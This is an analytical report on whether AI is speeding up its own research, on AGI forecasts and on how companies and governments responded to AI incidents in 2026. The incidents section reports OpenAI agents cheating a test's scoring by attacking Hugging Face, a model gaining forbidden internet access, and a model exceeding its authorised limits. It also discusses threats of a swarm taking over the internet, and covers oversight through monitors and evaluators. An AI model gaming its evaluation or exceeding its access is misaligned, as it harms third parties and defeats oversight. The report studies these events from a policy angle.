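People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. This is a good reason to discount surveys in which engineers estimate their own gains. The trial is not evidence that AI tools slow people down today, because the tools are much better now.

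METR has also tested what AI agents can add by themselves, using a public contest in which programmers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The programmers made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1 per cent gain took about 16 hours of human work. It then gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each to improve it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that AI agents have so far made only small contributions.

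Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that quickly picks all the low apples in an orchard but leaves people to climb for the rest. A better robot reaches a little higher, so each new model brings a burst of progress that soon runs out. If half the cost of training comes from a process that AI can improve and half from one that it cannot, making the first process free would only double the efficiency. The comparison stops being reassuring if robots learn to climb, meaning that agents can find the harder improvements too. The METR contest tested this ability, because people had already found the easy improvements.

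CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes the resulting disagreement. Some observers see the beginning of Good's loop, while others compare AI to tools like spreadsheets, which made people more productive without setting off an intelligence explosion. By the Anthropic index, AI led a quarter of the company's research, which a spreadsheet could not do, but this figure is consistent with both views of where the trend is going.

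### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues made the most direct attempt to find out whether AI progress is speeding itself up. They measure capability with Epoch's index. In past data, software that is about 15 per cent more efficient raises a model's score by one point. They also estimate that software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so a given percentage increase in research effort yields about the same percentage increase in efficiency (r is about 1). If one extra point of AI capability makes research about 15 per cent more productive, the improved research will produce another point, and the process can sustain itself. If one point adds less than that, progress also depends on continually adding chips and staff.

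Cunningham and colleagues then estimated how much each point has added to engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Engineers at Anthropic later reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point (4^(1/16) = 1.09), well short of 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and labour is only one of the things research needs.

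The conclusion is less secure than it sounds because it depends on how fast software has improved. The paper uses an estimate that software becomes three times as efficient every year, but it also lists an estimate of ten times a year. If the higher estimate is right and research effort still triples, r, the strength of the loop, is about 2.1. The acceleration sustains itself when r is above 1. The table shows r in each case.

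| Yearly gain in software efficiency | If AI doubles productivity | If AI quadruples productivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threefold | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Tenfold | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Only the most generous combination passes the threshold, and it relies on the engineers' own estimate of their productivity. So Cunningham and colleagues are probably right that the loop is not yet self-sustaining. But the 9 per cent is an average over about a year and a half, and they think the value of each point has been rising. If productivity had doubled over the last four points, the latest gain would be 19 per cent a point, above their threshold. They therefore do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

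Better data would quickly reduce the uncertainty about whether AI progress is speeding itself up. AI companies know how much they spend on staff, experiments and AI agents, and how much computing power they used to train their recent models. They publish very little of this, so the answer depends on guesses about these numbers.

### The warning of September 2026

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published by Chan, Winter and colleagues on 28 September 2026, argues that fully automating AI research and development could compress years of AI progress into months or less. It tells governments to prepare for a possible intelligence explosion. The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

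Their central argument is that AI researchers can be copied. Only a few thousand people now work on the most advanced models, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more. According to 董, they cite research on three areas of AI that puts the returns to research, r, at about 1.2 to 1.9. If companies automated all AI research and returns stayed that high, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

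Going from 3,000 researchers to 3 million is a thousandfold increase. If labour counts for a third of research output, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, this raises the pace of research tenfold before any feedback from that faster progress. A tenfold speed-up is therefore possible without an especially high r, but only if AI systems can do the whole job, including the parts that people find hardest to specify, such as deciding which problems are worth working on. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers in 64 per cent of a set of research decisions, compared with 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. However, choosing a good next step is easier than running a research programme for a year.

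The Greek technology site InfoCom, citing Axios, reports that Chan and colleagues acknowledge limited hardware, work that is hard to automate and diminishing returns to research as the main obstacles. They consider an explosion uncertain. They and Cunningham and colleagues can both be right, because Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the loop sustains itself now, while Chan and colleagues asked what could happen after full automation. Anthropic's index grew from 1 to 26 per cent in five months, which is a reason to take the question about full automation seriously before the answer to the question about the present changes.

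The signatures carry some weight because Pachocki and Clark can see data that outsiders cannot. Their companies benefit when investors believe in rapid progress, but they signed in a personal capacity, and calling for government supervision is not a usual way to attract investment. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) found, in interviews with 25 researchers, that those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. This may be because the companies' researchers know more, or because people who expect an explosion prefer to work where they think it will happen.

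### A century in a decade

Faster AI research would matter most if it also sped up progress in other technologies. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI could bring about a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. They start with how fast the AI workforce could grow. The cost of running a model of a given ability has fallen about tenfold a year, and the hardware available to run such models has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Together these trends could support 25 times as many AI workers each year, while the number of human researchers grows by only a few per cent.

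A rough calculation shows why they think even much slower growth would be enough. If human research effort grows by 4 per cent a year, it multiplies about fifty-fold in a century. To fit the same growth into a decade, AI has to increase total research effort by about 48 per cent a year. At 25-fold a year, AI labour would grow fifty-fold in about 15 months, so the estimate would hold even if the trends slowed a lot.

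It depends much more on the assumption that AI labour can replace human research labour, including in fields where results are slow and hard to judge. Clinical trials would still take years, and research needs laboratories, materials and volunteers, none of which grows 25-fold a year, so ten years might bring a century's progress in mathematics and much less in medicine.

Cunningham and colleagues think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely at first in abilities that a computer can check automatically, such as programming and mathematics, than in the broader abilities that drive the economy. Economic statistics might then look ordinary while AI systems became far better at writing software and improving other AI systems. Computers can also largely check the work of finding security flaws, so AI systems could become harder to control well before progress in general sped up.

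## Whether people and institutions can respond in time

Premise 5, that safeguards will not be ready in time, is hard to test because nobody knows how long people have before superintelligence arrives or how long they need to prepare for it. Forecasters have published many estimates of when advanced AI will arrive, but estimates of how long preparation will take are much rarer. The incidents of 2026 do give some idea of how quickly companies and governments notice a problem with AI, find its cause and act on it.

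### When might it arrive?

Few forecasts are about superintelligence itself. Most are about artificial general intelligence (AGI) or some earlier milestone, and their definitions differ so much that the dates alone are misleading.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses one of the strictest definitions of AGI. A commercial system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. In April and May 2026 the institute asked a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a good record of predicting world events) when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed.

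The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concerns a narrower milestone, the *automated coder*, which exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who works on the project, moved his median date for it (the date by which he thinks it is as likely as not) from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists a further update from November, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, whose title suggests that the project's dates have moved earlier again.

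In July 2026, users of the public forecasting site Metaculus expected a "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general AI in October 2032. The weaker system has to pass a handful of tests, including an old video game. The general one also has to be able to assemble a model car from written instructions.

In the largest survey, which AI Impacts has run since 2016, researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in a leading journal estimate when there will be an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The estimate in the latest round was 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

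| Forecast | Milestone | Median date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Futures (Kokotajlo), early 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
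| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | All occupations open to automation | 2098 |

Different definitions explain part of the spread. An AI company might be able to do without human programmers many years before a machine could outperform good lawyers, accountants and teachers at a reasonable price, so one person could accept both 2028 and 2050. But definitions do not explain the gap between the two AI Impacts dates. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation they would be unable to take over for another 56 years. The survey's researchers do not know why the gap is so large, although the wording of the questions probably contributes. No single date should carry much weight when it moves by half a century with the wording.

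The sample has problems too. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and analysed 1,580 replies. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts drew its names from. The answers were also more than 18 months old when the results came out in September 2026.

The direction in which forecasts have moved is more informative than any single date. In 2016 the surveyed researchers put the even chance 45 years away, in 2061. Eight years later, 2061 was 37 years away, but they put the even chance only 18 years away. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found that every group of forecasters it reviewed had shortened its estimates in recent years, and that none of the groups was especially reliable.

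Recent forecasts of near-term progress have mostly been too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared various predictions with the 18 months up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The institute's own survey asked experts how long a software task the best AI would complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026. The record at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

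The record covers only eighteen months, and someone who underestimated progress on software tests in 2026 could still overestimate progress across all occupations by 2040. Musk's forecast for 2025 proved too early. Still, the record makes it harder to dismiss the early dates as hype.

Opinion about when superintelligence will arrive seems to have shifted as well. The website Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that only 12.7 per cent thought it might take more than 25 years. In Etzioni's survey ten years earlier, 92.5 per cent had chosen more than 25 years or never. The two samples are small and very different, so the size of the change is uncertain. Most of the 2026 respondents also thought that superintelligence would need a technical breakthrough, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle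 l'humanité ?*, and nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come.

### What a median of 2050 leaves out

The chance that AGI arrives early can be substantial even when the median forecast is distant. The institute's experts gave AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100. Their probabilities for particular dates assume that it does, so multiplying them by 0.8 gives the overall chances.

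| By the end of | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

These figures are rough because they combine the panel's median answers to separate questions. By these figures, AGI has an even chance of arriving by about 2057, later than the headline date of 2050, but also a one-in-five chance of arriving within 13 years.

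Suppose the work on control is equally likely to end in 2039, 2050 or 2065, regardless of when AGI comes. The probability that AGI comes first is 20 per cent if the work ends in 2039, 40 per cent if it ends in 2050 and 60 per cent if it ends in 2065, so the overall probability is 40 per cent. Someone who compared only the middle dates would miss this risk, because they would expect the work to end in 2050, seven years before AGI.

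The example treats the two dates as unrelated, although AI that speeds up AI research might also speed up research on control. AGI also falls short of superintelligence, so if the takeoff from one to the other is slow, people may have years more than these dates suggest. They may have less time to prepare for other dangers, since a system can do serious damage without matching people in every profession.

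### The incidents of 2026

Wiener argued that people lose control of a machine if it finishes before they can notice, understand and act. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a cybersecurity test, measures those steps fairly cleanly. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises what METR and Redwood Research found when OpenAI asked them to investigate. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test calculated their scores and how to cheat it.

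| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the attack ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 3 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible | 7 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a pause in some of its training | 36 |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood publish their findings | 44 |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest planned training run | 46 |

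The victim publicly disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents had carried it out. OpenAI traced the attack a week after it had ended, too late to stop it. This is exactly the problem Wiener described, and it arose without superintelligence.

The 29 days between tracing the attack and announcing the pause are harder to judge. OpenAI had started to contain the agents on 20 July, and it needed time to find out what had gone wrong before it could decide which training to stop. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company both paused training and moved resources to safety work.

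People took much longer to notice an intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal, a government website for the public health insurance system. AI agents gained access in June, but the intrusion was not discovered until August, and the Australian government did not learn of it until someone else told it in September. Until then, it could not respond by checking its records, warning anyone or changing its defences.

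OpenAI responded faster to its next known problem. On 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access during training, which OpenAI had meant to prevent. The company stopped that training run, and by 25 September it had announced that it was pausing other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any work in which they used tools. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days, which implies that it began on the day of the incident. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

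The pause is good evidence against the view that AI companies never stop for anything. In July OpenAI took a week to learn that its agents were involved, but in September it reacted within days at most. The September incident was easier to handle, though, because it happened inside the company's own training run and did little harm. Outsiders also still depended on OpenAI for news. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, appeared on 24 October, more than three weeks after the date Radar Digital gives for the restart.

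A week's delay was tolerable in July because the agents were pursuing a better test score and did minimal economic damage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have been catastrophic. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He gave no calculation, so this is best treated as a worry from someone with unusually good information. If he is even roughly right, a response that takes a week would come too late.

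### How long a law takes

Legislatures work much more slowly. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act, the most comprehensive law on AI to date, in April 2021.

| Date | Step | Time since the proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2023 | The European Parliament and national governments agree on the main points | 2 years 8 months |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 3 years 3 months |
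| August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models | 4 years 3 months |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 5 years 3 months |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 6 years 7 months |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 7 years 3 months |

The last two dates are postponements, from August 2026 and August 2027. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the first set of high-risk duties would have applied to companies. The Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed for compliance were not ready. Premise 5 was therefore true of an ordinary safeguard. Lawmakers responded by postponing the deadline, which they cannot do with the arrival of superintelligence unless developers slow down.

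AI changed a great deal while the law was under way. ChatGPT came out more than a year and a half after the Commission made its proposal, and GPT-4 appeared two years into the process. By March 2026, five months before the Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models, the best time horizon in METR's tests was more than 270 times that of GPT-4.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, a wise, walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. Treebeard takes a whole day to greet another tree, and two hobbits have to persuade him to defend his forest from an army that is already cutting it down. Amodei points out that AI models, by contrast, went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in only four years. The comparison is less gloomy than he makes it sound, because in the novel Treebeard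 and his fellows decide after three days of discussion and march in time to win.

Slowness had some advantages in Europe too. The 2021 proposal contained no specific rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations and strengthened them after ChatGPT came out, so a law passed quickly in 2021 would have missed the systems that now cause most concern. Europe acquired enforcement powers over such models three years and eight months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. That is still a long time in AI, but counting from the release is a fairer way to measure how long lawmakers need to respond to something new.

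California was quicker. Its law on the most advanced models, SB 53, went from introduction to signature in under nine months in 2025 and took effect in January 2026, although the governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California also sued OpenAI after the summer's incidents, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as just one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI has not yet answered that allegation at trial. A lawsuit can begin within months of an incident, but it mostly deals with harm that has already happened.

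A slow legislature can still make a fast response possible by granting the necessary powers in advance, much as an operator may be allowed to switch off a faulty machine before she understands the fault. Once legislators have specified which test results justify stopping a release, officials can act on them in days. The EU now has something like this, since the Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a dangerous general-purpose model. But the AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, and the July attack came from agents in an internal test.

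Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for American legislation that would partly close this gap. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes them in detail:

- Companies would have to assess risks before they begin to train or internally use a new frontier model, as well as before release, and publish serious incidents.
- Government agencies or approved outsiders would test models and could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
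- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with almost the same access as employees.
- Companies would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and the responsible agency could extend the wait.
- Models above a given level of ability would have to meet matching safety and security standards before training or deployment could continue.

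These rules would cover internal tests such as the one in July, and the Australian government might have learned sooner if companies had been required to publish incidents. But the rules are still proposals, and Congress would have to pass them. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, noted that control of Washington was about to shift and that calls for restrictions were growing. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed without waiting for Congress.

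### Slowing down

If institutions cannot work faster, people can try to slow AI development, as Amodei proposed in September 2026. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. This claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch's index, which rose at a steady rate, or with Anthropic's own finding that month that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. He may have seen something in unreleased models that public tests miss. His case for slowing down also rests on the Hugging Face attack, which is much better documented than the acceleration.

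He stressed that pacing does not mean halting. His plan has three steps: independent evaluators inside every leading company, limits on the pace of progress agreed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

Amodei thinks the pause Musk and others requested in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He considers current models an "almost endless gold mine" and thinks another year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good answer to Ng and others who thought early work would be wasted, because he shares their reasoning but argues that useful work is now possible.

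Other people in the industry wanted to slow down too. More than 1,100 employees signed the appeal *Pacing the Frontier*, which Amodei linked to in his essay. AI companies depend on these people and would find it hard to ignore them if they did more than sign. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman agreed on the need for pacing and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators.

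OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside organisations. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers and test whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will study models during training. An evaluator already inside OpenAI can investigate an incident on the first day, whereas METR and Redwood published their findings six weeks after the July attack.

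Governments moved quickly by their own standards. On 25 September, 74 days after the attack ended, the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents, along with further talks. Four days later President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, but it has had some effect, since OpenAI cited its commitments under it as one reason for admitting the four organisations.

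Anthropic went further on 30 November, announcing that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. It also began an experiment in which it waits 14 days after training a record-setting model before using it for research on making later models more capable.

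Making that wait compulsory for every model would limit how often new ones appear, which a single delay cannot do. In Ord's example, the first cycle takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so an unlimited number of models appear within 24 months. If every model had to wait 90 days before helping with its successor, no cycle could be much shorter than three months, and at most four new models would appear in those 24 months. Researchers would have three months to study each one. The rule would not limit how much better each model was than the last, so one very large improvement could still leave researchers unable to keep up. A company could also describe forbidden research as safety work, and evaluators would have to be able to tell the difference.

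A few hours after Anthropic's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Premise 4 (that the party that falls behind loses control) is about the gap in ability, and this kind of limit would address that gap more directly than a limit on speed. But it requires a way to measure the gap, and regulators have no unit for intelligence, just as Bostrom's equation had none.

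### Are the pauses real?

Critics on both sides doubt that these measures achieve much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one, and that the company decides for itself when its security is good enough. Anthropic also kept releasing new models, on 22 September and 9 November, shortly before its shares began trading on 19 November. The blogger accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because its prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

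The blogger's objections show why outside evaluators matter more than announcements, but they are weaker as evidence of bad faith. A company that delays its next model will naturally keep selling its current ones, and a reader replying to *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) noted that moving researchers away from capabilities work is also costly.

Zvi raises the opposite objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's good practices will push competitors to match them, which he calls a race to the top. Zvi considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, so he sees little benefit in competitors matching them while the race to build it continues. His objection is the more serious one if control requires solving an open scientific problem rather than careful engineering, a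 question on which Bostrom and LeCun have long disagreed.

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much this is a coordination problem, because each of them could simply stop. OpenAI's 11-day pause partly supports his claim, since a leading company stopped alone and survived, but it does not show that a company could stop for a year.

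### The case against slowing down

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, citing Meta's decision to delay one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. His example shows that a company can hold back a model without an agreement. Voluntary delay works best for dangers that a company discovers before release and that mostly threaten its own customers and reputation. It works less well when the danger is to everyone, because the company that waits bears all the losses from waiting and receives only a small part of the benefit.

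President Trump's objection is about rivals. He vowed never to "stifle" AI, and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The same article quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times as calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Each side therefore has reason to suspect that a slowdown would help the other. Amodei gives the Chinese some grounds for suspicion, because he wants to cooperate with China on safety while keeping American export restrictions against it.

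Researchers disagree about the pace of AI development. In the Cybernews survey, nearly 40 per cent wanted slower development of the most powerful models, 15.7 per cent wanted a temporary halt and about a quarter preferred the present speed. The survey had 103 respondents, so it shows little more than that support for slowing down and support for the present speed are both common. Amodei considers a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because people would lose the benefits of AI. Bostrom gave the same reason for not waiting too long.

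Trump's objection is strongest against a long slowdown. Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic's six-week delay is well within either lead, but it is only about a ninth of the shortest delay Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. A one-year delay would use up most or all of the American lead even if every American company took part, and a two-year delay would exceed it. A delay that long therefore requires Chinese companies to slow down too. By December 2026, the American and Chinese governments had agreed on a way to report incidents and on further talks.
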